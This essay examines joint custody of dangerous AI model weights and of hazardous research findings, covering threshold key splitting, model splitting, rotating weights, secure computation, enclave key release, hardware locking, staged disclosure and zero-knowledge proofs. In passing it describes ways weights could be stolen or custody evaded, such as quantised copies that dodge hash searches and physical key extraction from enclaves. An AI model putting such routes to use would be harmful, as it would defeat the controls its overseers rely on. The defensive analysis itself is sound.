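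Custodians who answer questions about a secret need to limit the total number of answers they give, as well as the number per day. The total should cover all askers together, because five institutions with ten questions each can pool fifty answers. Custodians also have to decide which questions they will refuse before they work out the answers, because if they refuse only when the true answer is dangerous, the refusal reveals that it is dangerous.

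## Custody of dangerous AI models

SecureDNA's keyservers only have to raise numbers to a power. A language model does billions of multiplications for every word it generates, so joint control is much harder and developers don't usually attempt it. The company that trained a model keeps the weights and decides who may use them.

In two cases in 2026, the AI company Anthropic decided whether outside bodies could test its models. In the first, it judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation, was the only body outside the United States that got access to judge the model's safety. Within a week, the institute warned that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency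 concerns* (2026) describes the second case, in which Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing.

Developers limit what a single employee can do. The stronger protections Anthropic announced for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included two-party authorisation for access to model weights. This two-person rule, like the one the US Air Force uses, makes theft by one insider harder. It doesn't restrain the company, because the same executives can give orders to both people. Joint custody needs custodians whom the developer can't instruct or dismiss.

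In its table of security controls for model weights, RAND, a US research organisation, recommends encryption, role-based access, guards and regular backups, but none of the controls requires two people to act together. Backups protect against loss, but each one is another copy that a custody scheme would have to account for.

The easiest way to share control of a model is to encrypt its weights and divide the key among custodians. An ordinary server can encrypt a terabyte in well under an hour. But whoever controls the machine that decrypts the model to run it can also copy it. Copying a terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. This method therefore suits a model that the custodians expect to leave unused for years. Decrypting it every month for testing would give a thief twelve opportunities a year to copy it.

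### Giving each party part of the network

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes the results to the next. *Model splitting* gives different layers to different parties.

*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes a split in which Alice holds the first layer of the model and Bob holds the rest. Alice puts the input through her layer and sends the results to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the information Alice needs to adjust her layer. Neither can run or train the model alone. This takes little more computation than running the model normally.

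However, a layer protects much less than a share does. Two shares of a 3-of-5 key reveal nothing about the key, but most of a network is a good start on the rest. To find out how good, Martic and colleagues trained several networks, replaced part of each with random numbers and retrained it. They measured the difficulty as

difficulty = cost of retraining ÷ cost of original training,

where both costs are for reaching the same level of performance. A difficulty of 1 would mean that the remaining layers gave a thief no help at all.

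Two image-recognition networks needed about 40% of the original training to recover fully, and often much less to reach a lower standard. Networks that played video games were harder to complete, because a damaged network plays badly and so generates poor experience to learn from. One type of game-playing network recovered much more easily when the researchers let it reuse experience saved from its fully trained version. The number of missing weights made little difference, so a party holding a very large layer may have no more control than one holding a small layer.

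These networks were tiny by current standards. Martic and colleagues also stress that 40% is only an upper limit on the difficulty, because they tried only a few retraining methods and faster ones probably exist. Even if the figure held for a model that cost $100 million to train, a thief with most of the layers could complete it for $40 million, which might stop a criminal gang but not a government or a rival company.

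Splitting also lacks a threshold. If one party's computer is switched off, the model stops, and if a party loses its layer, somebody has to retrain it. Researchers have also attacked related schemes. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) cites some who recovered weights from a scheme that shuffled them, and others who reconstructed users' inputs from the intermediate results that parts of a split network exchange.

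### Weights that change every thirty seconds

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses theft by someone who collects a model's layers one at a time. The team works at Pluralis Research, which wants large groups of strangers to train a model on their own computers and share the income from it. The plan makes commercial sense only if no participant can leave with the whole model.

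A model with two layers of one weight each illustrates the method. If the first layer multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 7, together they multiply it by 42. The participants then double the first weight to 12 and halve the second to 3.5, which leaves the product at 42. But a thief who copied the 6 before this change and the 3.5 after it has a model that multiplies by 21.

In a real network, each layer has a large table of weights, so the participants use random tables of numbers instead of the 2, along with the tables that undo them, and then discard these tables. On a language model with about a billion weights, changing the weights this way every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use. When the researchers combined layers copied at different times, the resulting network performed about as badly as an untrained one. Retraining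 it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch.

Long and colleagues simulated the method on single machines, and they assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls every part at once. Those assumptions may be reasonable with thousands of strangers, but five custodians could collude by copying their layers at the same moment and combining them. The method is therefore closest to a share refresh, which stops a thief who collects shares gradually but not custodians who collude.

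It also has a known weakness. Someone who sees the values passed between two layers for the same inputs at two different times may be able to work out how the weights changed in between. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent in their setting, but a custodian who is allowed to choose the test questions could more easily repeat them.

They also warn that nobody can inspect or disable the weights of such a model, which could help people run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. This is a serious objection for a dangerous model, because custodians need to be able to examine it and, if necessary, destroy it.

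### Running a model on divided weights

Secure multi-party computation could let custodians run a model while every weight stayed divided among them. In principle, this suits a 3-of-5 scheme well, because two custodians together would learn nothing about the weights and nobody would see them during an authorised use.

The difficulty begins with multiplication, which takes more custodians than recovering a number does. In the simplest method, all five custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme have to stay connected. Preparing random numbers in advance reduces the requirement to three, but somebody has to produce and store them.

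On an ordinary computer, most of the time needed to run a language model goes to multiplying by weights. Das and colleagues explain that in joint computation, the multiplications take relatively little time. Most of the time goes to the steps between them, such as turning scores into proportions, because the parties have to exchange many messages to carry them out.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) divides the calculation between two servers. On language models such as BERT, an early and fairly small one, the system ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as the best earlier system of its type, and the servers exchanged 9–16% less data. The servers hide each number by adding a random number to it. They need fresh random numbers for each run of the model, because if two values were hidden with the same random number, anyone could subtract one hidden value from the other and learn the difference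 between the real values.

The system is also designed to protect the user's text rather than the weights, which it treats as public by default. It assumes that the two servers follow the rules and don't collude, and that a dealer prepares the random material. If it were used for custody, that dealer would need as much scrutiny as the person who divides a key.

*Homomorphic encryption* avoids most of the messages by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Custodians could divide the key so that reading the result would take three of them. *MOAI* (2026) reports that a 12-layer version of BERT takes 2.36 minutes on a graphics processor for each input of up to 128 *tokens* (words or parts of words), averaged over a batch of 256 inputs. The full batch takes about ten hours. The system multiplies encrypted inputs by unencrypted weights, so it too would need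 more computation to hide the model.

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for running language models privately. The largest model any of them ran under conventional protection had 13 billion weights, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. Das and colleagues project that a model with about 70 billion weights would take minutes to hours per token, and that setup alone would require terabytes of traffic. A 500-token answer would take more than eight hours at one minute per token, or about three weeks at one hour per token. Even at the faster speed, a safety test needing a thousand such answers would take almost a year unless the custodians could run many at once.

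The projection is rough, because the published results are hard to compare. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems was directly comparable. The others differed in what they hid, what hardware they used or which overheads they counted. But a large model would need to run thousands of times faster before custodians could routinely test it this way, and more consistent measurement won't close that gap.

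### Releasing the key only to an enclave

A secure enclave is much faster because the weights are readable inside it, though not to the machine's owner. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured language models on NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for AI, and found that its confidential mode reduced throughput by 4–8%. The slowdown shrank as inputs and batches grew.

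*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes shared control through enclaves as hypothetical. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published a concrete design, an open specification called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for developers who want to let a customer run a model on the customer's own machines without letting the customer copy it.

The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. The builder of the model and a custodian both sign it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a post by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains how a key is released:

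1. The customer's enclave asks a *key broker*, a service that the custodian runs, for access to the model.
2. The broker replies with a random challenge that works only once.
3. The enclave returns evidence, signed by the hardware, that covers the challenge and a *measurement* of its software. The measurement is a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
4. The broker checks that the evidence is fresh and genuine and that the manifest lists this measurement.
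5. The broker encrypts the model's key so that only this enclave can read it.

The enclave also has to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the enclave must stop running the model and wipe the key.

In the public example, a simple case, the software correctly released a key to a program with an approved measurement and refused one to a program with a different measurement. But the evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and the example involved no model or enclave. All 91 tests that come with the specification passed, but this was OPAQUE's software checking itself, and the tests skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors.

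Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. Two independent builds of the software produced identical output across 5,948 files, so custodians could build the program themselves and confirm that it matches what they reviewed. These results come from OPAQUE itself, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

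Two weaknesses would remain even if every test were perfect. First, an approved measurement shows which program is running, but not that the program is safe. Siddique notes that an approved program can still export the weights if it has a function for doing so. Second, if an attacker has physically extracted a signing key from a chip, the broker can't distinguish the attacker's evidence from genuine evidence. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips.

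The manifest needs two signatures, but the example relies on a single broker. Whoever controls that broker may be able to take the key without satisfying any of the conditions. For joint custody, each of the five custodians could run a separate broker holding one share, and send that share to the enclave only after checking the evidence. The enclave would rebuild the key once it had three shares. This would combine the threshold with the speed of an enclave, though all the custodians would still depend on the same hardware.

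### A trial with two organisations

Anthropic and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, have tried joint approval on a small scale with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic wanted to keep its model private and the institute wanted to keep its test questions private. They put the model and the questions together in an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud.

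Each side first published a fake version of what it was protecting, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real thing. Staff on both sides then reviewed the code, the rules for its use and the evidence about the enclave, and either side could refuse. Once both had signed the code, the enclave received the model and the questions, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

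The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the remaining time, nearly 27 minutes, writing, checking and approving. Some participants found the technical detail excessive and wanted a simple indicator like the lock icon in a web browser. That would save time, but the signers at Bybit also trusted a simple display. A custodian of a dangerous model should probably accept the detail or pay someone independent to read it.

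In place of real secrets, the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and a test with five rows of biology questions. The trial is fair evidence that two organisations can agree on a computation and run it, but almost no evidence about keeping a valuable model safe from a determined attacker. Anthropic would also have kept its own copy of a real model, so the institute could veto a test in the enclave but not anything Anthropic did on its own computers.

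### Chips that lock a model

All these methods are less effective if the developer secretly keeps a copy of the weights from training. *Model locking* would build the control into the training chips. In a version for joint custody, the chips would encrypt the weights as they produced them and release the finished model only when several parties had authorised it, so the developer would never have a readable copy to hide.

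*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes model locking in a plan for halting dangerous AI training worldwide. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of the plan's mechanisms from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and acknowledge that not all are ready for use, especially those that need hardware changes.

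Several problems would need solving. A developer could train on older chips without the lock, so Al Ramiah and colleagues combine hardware controls with tracking of chips and limits on their sale. Thousands of chips exchange data during training, and the lock would have to protect every connection between them. Engineers often need to look inside a model when training goes wrong, and the lock could prevent this. The manufacturer might also keep a way to open every lock, which would make it a new dealer whom everyone had to trust.

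Few developers would choose such chips unless a law or contract required it. The same is true of simpler forms of joint custody, because the developer has to give up the sole control it starts with.

### A one-terabyte model with five custodians

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion weights, which fill one terabyte at two bytes each. It agrees to split the encryption key among itself, two governments, an auditor and a court-appointed trustee, so that any three of the five can reconstruct it. An independent archive keeps a second copy of the encrypted file. The parties plan to run the model only in an enclave.

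| Stage | Readable weights | Encrypted file | What the custodians have | Who can run the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training machines and saved versions | None yet | No shares of any use | The developer alone |
| Storage | None, if the developer erased every copy | Developer and archive | One share each | Any three custodians with the file |
| Use | Inside the enclave | Developer, archive and enclave | One share each, with three sent to the enclave | The approved team, through the enclave |
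| Emergency | Inside the enclave | Unchanged | Unchanged | The team named in the emergency approval |

During training, the developer has the complete model. The weights are in the memory of many processors, and the software regularly saves the unfinished model so that a breakdown doesn't waste months of work. The custodians can generate their key jointly, so that the developer never knows it, and inspectors can watch the staff erase the saved versions. But an engineer may have made a copy the month before. If the engineer rounded each weight to four bits, the copy would take up only 250 gigabytes and might work nearly as well. Rounding would also change the file's hash, so a search for the original hash would miss the copy.

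Ten groups of three custodians can open the model, but the custodians may not be fully independent of one another. The auditor may rely on the developer's fees, and the trustee answers to a court in one of the two countries. If the developer and the auditor always act together, and the trustee always sides with that country's government, the five custodians form three blocs with two, two and one shares. Any two blocs can then open the model, and no bloc can open it or block an opening alone, so the arrangement is in effect a 2-of-3 scheme.

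If the developer, the auditor and the trustee are all in the first government's country, that government holds one of the five shares and can put legal pressure on the holders of three others. The other government might believe it had joined a system of joint control when the other holders could act without its share. Choosing an auditor from a third country and a trustee from a fourth would leave no country with more than two shares.

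The developer asks for a week of tests. Three custodians sign a request that specifies the encrypted file, the software, the team and the end date. They check the enclave's evidence on their own equipment, then send their shares to the enclave. The enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the model and gives the team only the model's answers. At the end of the week, it wipes the key and the weights.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this model's weights alone would need at least thirteen. Trask and colleagues warn that clusters of enclaves create new ways for information to leak, for instance through the timing of messages between processors. The small trial is therefore weak evidence about a model of this size. If an attacker extracts the key during the week, refreshing the shares afterwards won't help, because the key still opens every copy of the encrypted file. Encrypting the archive's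 copy with a new key helps only if the attacker hasn't already taken a copy encrypted with the old key.

Suppose attackers are breaking into power companies, and the developer wants to use the model to find the flaws they are exploiting. If each of the five custodians independently has an 80% chance of answering within six hours, there is a 94% chance that at least three will answer and a 74% chance that at least four will. Those who answer would still have to agree, but with a threshold of three, absence is a fairly small problem.

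In an emergency, a custodian may want to stop a test that has already begun. If three custodians have to renew the enclave's permission every day, any three can stop the test by refusing, but one custodian alone can't. The parties could let any custodian pause a test for 48 hours, once per request. It makes sense to require fewer people to stop a test than to start one, because a pause only delays the test by two days, while a leak is permanent.

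If the developer goes bankrupt, the other four custodians can still open the archive's copy. However, a bankruptcy trustee normally has a duty to raise money for creditors, who might want to sell the model to the highest bidder. The court order should therefore give the custody trustee a separate duty to follow the charter, and someone else should look after the creditors.

### A check on power, and its price

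The best argument for joint custody is that it limits concentrated power. A company whose model can hack into critical infrastructure could use it against competitors or critics, and perhaps only a few employees would know. A government with sole control would pose a similar danger and also have an army. In the 3-of-5 scheme, neither the developer nor either government can run the model without at least two other institutions. This is a stronger check than a promise to consult people or an inspection after the event.

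The argument depends on the developer having no other copy. If it kept one, joint custody could make matters worse, because other people would relax, believing the model was locked away. Nobody can reliably rule out another copy of a model that a company trained on its own machines. Joint custody is more convincing as protection against other dangers, such as a later change of management, a thief who arrives after the developer has erased its own copies, or a government that wants to seize the model. A developer that is honest today can use it to limit what its successors can do.

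Delay is a drawback, especially for a model that can find security flaws, because defenders may need it while the custodians are still reading the request. The custodians could approve a type of defensive work for a month at a time, but they would then know less about each use. How much delay is acceptable depends on whether a weaker model that isn't in custody could do the same work. The custodians should ask about this, since a weaker model will often be enough.

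Deadlock is harder to avoid when governments take part. In the plain 3-of-5 scheme, the developer, the auditor and the trustee can open the model even if both governments object. A government may refuse to join on those terms. If each government gets a veto instead, a trade dispute could keep the model closed for years. That may be acceptable for a model that is mainly dangerous, but not for one that hospitals or power companies depend on.

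Critics also point out that five custodians give thieves more places to attack. This is a weak objection to dividing a key, because a thief would have to obtain three shares instead of breaching a single holder. The objection is stronger if every custodian also stores the encrypted file, or if custodians' staff learn enough about the model to help someone build another.

Rival developers may determine whether custody works. If another company trains an equivalent model nine months later, custody has kept the dangerous ability out of circulation for nine months at most. That time may still be valuable, for example for repairing software that the model could attack. But once the competitor starts selling its model, the first developer will press the custodians to release the one it locked up. A developer that expects this might refuse to join, even if it supports custody.

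A rival's model ends the first developer's monopoly, but it also gives somebody a powerful model without any custodians. Joint custody is therefore most useful when very few companies could train an equivalent, or when the others accept the same rules. The custodians should decide in advance what evidence about a rival would justify opening the model. Similar scores on general benchmarks wouldn't be enough, because models with similar scores can differ greatly in what they can do for an attacker. The custodians would need results from the same tests of dangerous abilities on both models, so the rival would have to let somebody test its model.

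## Custody of dangerous findings

A rival needs money and thousands of processors to reproduce a model held in custody, but may need only a good hint to reproduce a finding. The people who made the finding also remember it, and others may discover it independently. The finding can therefore spread without anyone opening the custodians' file.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea, even without details. The idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that the bomb works makes it more likely that someone will copy it. An *attention hazard*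 arises when someone points out which of many known facts are the most dangerous.

Threshold custody works well for data hazards, which are hard to memorise, but is much weaker against idea hazards. It can also create an attention hazard, because an adversary who hears that five institutions are guarding something will want to know what it is. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

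### Dividing an evaluator's report

Suppose a team of evaluators finds that a new AI model gives serious help with a hazardous laboratory procedure. The team could lock up the whole report, but then nobody would act on it. It makes more sense to divide the report by content:

| Part | What it contains | Main hazard | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model gives serious help with a certain kind of procedure | Attention | The developer, regulators and other evaluators, and perhaps the public |
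| Summary of the evidence | How the team tested the model, how much it helped and how sure the team is | Idea | The developer's safety staff, a government body and a second team of evaluators |
| Procedure | The questions, the model's answers and the experts' corrections | Data | The few people who repair the safeguards or check the repair |

The conclusion should stay out of custody, because it is a warning. The developer may have to delay a release because of it, and regulators may have to ask whether other models have the same problem. The public version can leave out the name of the pathogen and the step where the model helped most.

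The summary has to persuade a sceptical reader without teaching them the method. The team can test this by asking a specialist who hasn't seen the method how much of it they could reconstruct from the summary. A specialist who succeeds will then know the method, so the team should choose someone it would have trusted with it anyway. Restricting access to a short list of named readers is enough protection for most summaries. Those readers need to read the summary quickly and discuss it with one another, which threshold custody would make difficult.

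That leaves the procedure to put under threshold custody. It is short enough for the team to split the text itself, without relying on encryption. But while the model is still in use, anyone who asks it the right questions can get the answers again, so the developer needs those questions immediately.

The developer doesn't need the experts' corrections, though, so they can go into custody on the first day. The developer's staff can produce the model's answers themselves, but the corrections show which answers were right and how to fix the others, which probably makes them the most dangerous pages in the report. The questions and answers can follow once the developer has repaired the safeguards. The custodians might later open the file to check whether a new model has the same flaw, or to settle a dispute about the conclusion. If neither seems likely, the team should destroy the procedure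 instead.

There seems to be no public example of a research body or AI evaluator placing a finding in threshold custody, so this use remains a proposal, though a body that had done it might well not disclose it. In the nearest published design, *GovernR* (2023), a repository stores encrypted research data, and auditors can open a file by combining two shares of its key if the researcher has left the institution. The design is for ordinary data and audits, not dangerous results. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the enclave trial by Anthropic and the UK institute as shared governance of an evaluation, but the arrangement didn't cover what happened to a dangerous result afterwards.

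### Binding people who cannot forget

The evaluators still remember much of what they locked away, and the threshold for disclosing that is in effect one, because any of them could do it alone. If eight of them could each publish the method, the unilateralist's curse applies to those eight, whatever the custodians decide.

Bostrom lists ways firms protect what their employees know, including non-disclosure agreements, physical security, doing work in-house and pay that discourages people from leaving. An evaluation team could use all of these. Like a custodian's deposit, a non-disclosure agreement deters only people who fear what they would lose by breaking it. It could also silence an evaluator who thinks the developer is ignoring the danger, so it should name an outside body to which evaluators may report such a concern, including the details if necessary.

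The team has more options before it finds anything. One group could test the early steps of the procedure and another the later steps, without seeing each other's records, so that each person remembers only half. But somebody still has to combine the results, and the groups may miss a danger that appears only when the steps are combined. The team can also read the model's answers only on machines that stay in the laboratory, so that nobody takes home notes to refresh their memory.

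A discoverer may need protection as well as restraint. Bostrom uses the term *knowing-too-much hazard* for cases where information makes its holder a target. A kidnapper who wants the method can bypass the custodians and target an evaluator who knows it. Giving that evaluator a share as well would give the kidnapper another reason to target them.

### The odds of rediscovery

Even perfectly discreet evaluators can't stop other people from making the same discovery. If others find a result at an average rate of r times a year, and each moment is as likely as any other, the chance that nobody else has found it after t years is

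P = e^(−rt),

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance after two years is e^(−1), or 37%. The average wait for the first rediscovery is 1/r, which here is also two years, but there is an even chance that it comes within 17 months.

| Rediscoveries a year | Still secret after 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 37% | 8% |
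| 2 | 37% | 2% | 0.005% |

The rates of separate groups add, so five laboratories that would each find the result once in ten years have a combined rate of 0.5 per year. The rate also tends to rise as tools improve and related results appear, and when it does, the formula underestimates the chance of rediscovery in later years. Custodians may never learn that somebody else has the result, because a hostile discoverer has a strong reason to keep it secret.

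### When delay harms the defenders

Suppose a defence against the procedure takes a year to build, and others find the result at a rate of 0.5 a year. Twenty engineers could work on the defence, and each has a 1% chance of leaking the procedure during that year.

| Policy | Chance that the procedure gets out before the defence is ready |
|---|---|
| The engineers work from the summary | 39% |
| The engineers get the procedure at once | 50% |
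| The custodians take six months to approve, then the engineers get the procedure | 61% |

If the summary is enough, sharing the procedure only adds risk. If the engineers need the procedure, the worst policy is to deliberate for six months and then approve. The engineers may also be able to work from the summary, but only slowly. In this example, they should ask for the procedure if working without it would take more than about five months longer.

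The figures are invented, and they count harmless and hostile rediscoveries equally. They still suggest that custody is worthwhile when the dangerous part is too long to remember, other people are unlikely to find it soon, and somebody will need it again but not urgently. A description of a weakness in a vaccine doesn't meet the last condition if the vaccine's makers need it urgently to design a better one. The custodians could avoid most of the delay by approving those makers in advance.

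### Simpler ways to keep a finding quiet

A single body can withhold the result. It can act within hours and never has to assemble a quorum, but it has all the weaknesses of a single holder. This arrangement may be acceptable for a finding that will stop being dangerous in a few months.

Staged disclosure is usually better when someone can repair the flaw. The discoverer tells the people responsible, waits while they fix it, and then publishes. An international standard covers this practice for computer security. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues note in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that software embargoes typically last a few months, but researchers often wait longer when the flaw is in hardware or a technical standard. In *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits recommends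 waiting another 30 days after a patch is ready before publishing in full, so that users have time to install it.

The evaluators in the example could use staged disclosure for the model's safeguards, because the developer can change them. But a new safeguard doesn't make the laboratory procedure safer, so publishing the procedure after the embargo would still be a mistake. The evaluators could disclose the flaw in the model in stages and keep the corrections in custody.

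Researchers sometimes publish early because they fear losing the credit. They can protect their claim by publishing only a hash of the report. If a rival later announces the same result, they reveal the report so that anyone can check that it matches the hash. A short finding needs a long random number added before hashing, because otherwise people could guess the finding and check their guess against the hash. The hash shows that the researcher had the text by the date the hash was published, but not that the text was correct. Somebody could publish hashes of ten conflicting reports and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

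### Proving a result without showing it

By March 2026, Babbush's quantum research team at Google had designed an attack on *elliptic-curve cryptography*, which protects the signatures on Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions, among many other things. The attack could forge those signatures using a quantum computer with fewer than half a million *physical qubits*, the basic units of such a machine. This was nearly a twentieth of earlier estimates, though nobody has built a quantum computer that large.

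The researchers wanted cryptocurrency owners to know how much less computing the attack now required, because people who overestimate the requirement may put off changing their systems. They did not want to publish the *circuits*, the exact sequences of operations the computer would perform, but an unsupported claim could itself damage confidence in the currencies. So they published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that Google also consulted the US government, and urge other research teams to do the same.

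The proof concerns the step that accounts for most of the attack's cost, the addition of two points on the curve. It works as follows:

1. The team published a hash of each secret circuit, which committed it to that circuit.
2. It wrote a program that runs a circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks every answer and counts the qubits and operations. An ordinary computer can do this for circuits of this type.
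3. The program derives the inputs from the circuit itself, so that the team couldn't simply choose inputs on which the circuit happened to work.
4. Other software ran the program and produced a short proof that the circuit had passed and was no larger than the team claimed. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all 9,024 tests about once in 8,000 attempts. This is good enough because the attack only needs a circuit that is right on most inputs. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also reveals two general features of their method, though neither would surprise an expert.

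About two weeks later, Trail of Bits produced a false proof that Google's software accepted. The software didn't check that every operation was of a recognised type, so a circuit could use Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations, without the program counting them. It also let a circuit erase a qubit by using it as both input and output, which a real quantum circuit can't do. The false proof claimed a circuit with no Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than Google's. Google fixed the bugs, which didn't affect the company's scientific claims. Trail of Bits says that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software, and that they don't replace eventual disclosure.

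The secret lasted two months. On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, with code, describing circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5–10% fewer Toffoli gates. The same day, in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), one of the Google researchers behind the proof, congratulated him and explained that the team's own earlier papers had revealed the idea. One of them, on a different quantum algorithm, had described a more compact way to multiply, which is the most resource-intensive part of adding two points. The team had not expected the secret to last the year.

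Gidney now thinks researchers should "just publish openly", and his reasons would apply to many dangerous findings. Announcing that a result is being kept secret draws attention, which in a small field could increase the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold. If the rate of rediscovery rose in proportion, from 0.005 to 0.5 a year, the chance that the result stayed secret for two years would fall from 99% to 37%. People also search with more confidence when they know a solution exists, and criminals can learn from the proof whom to threaten.

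A single rediscovery after two months suggests a rate of six a year, but is also compatible with rates from about 0.3 to 18. Gidney found his improvement around the middle of 2025, and nobody seems to have published a matching result in the months before Google's announcement. That fits his point about attention, but the paper on multiplication came out only four months before the announcement and may explain the timing just as well.

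Gidney reports that the announcement also led directly to a public challenge to improve such circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest of this kind, in which over a hundred people worked with AI agents. By 26 July, they had reduced the product of the qubit and Toffoli gate counts to just under half of Google's figure, although the paper warns that differences in the task and in how each team counts make the comparison inexact. The contest suited AI agents because a computer could score every attempt automatically. Rediscovery may therefore be speeding up most for findings that a computer can check, which are also the easiest to prove without revealing them.

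Dividing Google's circuits among custodians would not have kept the secret any longer, because Schrottenloher never needed the file. A proof of this kind also would not help the evaluators much. A program can check a circuit but not whether a laboratory procedure works, so a proof could show only that the model's answers had scored well on some test. A second team of evaluators would be more convincing.

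### Openings triggered by a match

Custodians usually decide on a request when it arrives. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which a matching fact, rather than a vote, opens the secret. Callisto, a US nonprofit for survivors of sexual assault and harassment, surveyed over 200 college survivors, and most thought reporting was worthwhile only if they knew they were not the only victim. But whoever reports first risks disbelief and retaliation.

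A Callisto user writes a report, and their computer encrypts it before sending it. The report includes an identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media address. A lawyer from outside Callisto can read the report only when a second user names the same person.

The system uses Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two, but has no dealer. A key server helps each user's computer turn the identifier into a keyed hash, much as SecureDNA's keyservers do for DNA. The same identifier always gives the same hash, which fixes a straight line, say 42 + 15x modulo 97. One user, at x = 1, submits 57, and another, at x = 2, submits 72. From these two values, the lawyers can compute 2·57 − 72 = 42, which lets them open both reports.

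Users thus consent to the opening when they submit their reports, although they can still change or delete them. They consent only to this opening, after which each user gets a lawyer and decides with the lawyer's help whether to take any action. In Callisto's earlier system for colleges, as the Skoll Foundation describes it, a user could choose to have a report go forward automatically after a match. Agreeing to that in advance is a much bigger commitment, because the user's circumstances may have changed by the time a second report arrives.

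Callisto's staff never have a key to the reports, so a court can't make them decrypt anything. Attorney-client privilege is meant to protect what the lawyers read.

A match shows that two users named the same person, but it doesn't show that either told the truth. Someone could submit a false report to open a genuine one, though only the lawyers would see it. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes a protocol called WhoToo that also protects the identity of the accused and makes false accusations traceable. The risk of false reports became more relevant as Callisto grew. Its system was at first open by invitation only, but Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault* lists a later version as open to anyone with an email address from a US college. The same listing rates the evidence for the programme as "Emerging", so its benefits are less well established than its design.

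A similar system could detect when a finding is no longer secret. Two laboratories could each deposit a keyed hash of a dangerous result and agree that a match would send both summaries to a body that prepares defences. The match would be direct evidence of rediscovery, which custodians can otherwise only estimate. This could work for a DNA sequence, as in the design by Baum and colleagues, but would be much harder for a method, because two laboratories would describe the same method in different words and get different hashes. Only the body preparing defences should hear about a match, since otherwise anyone could deposit guesses to find out what others had discovered.
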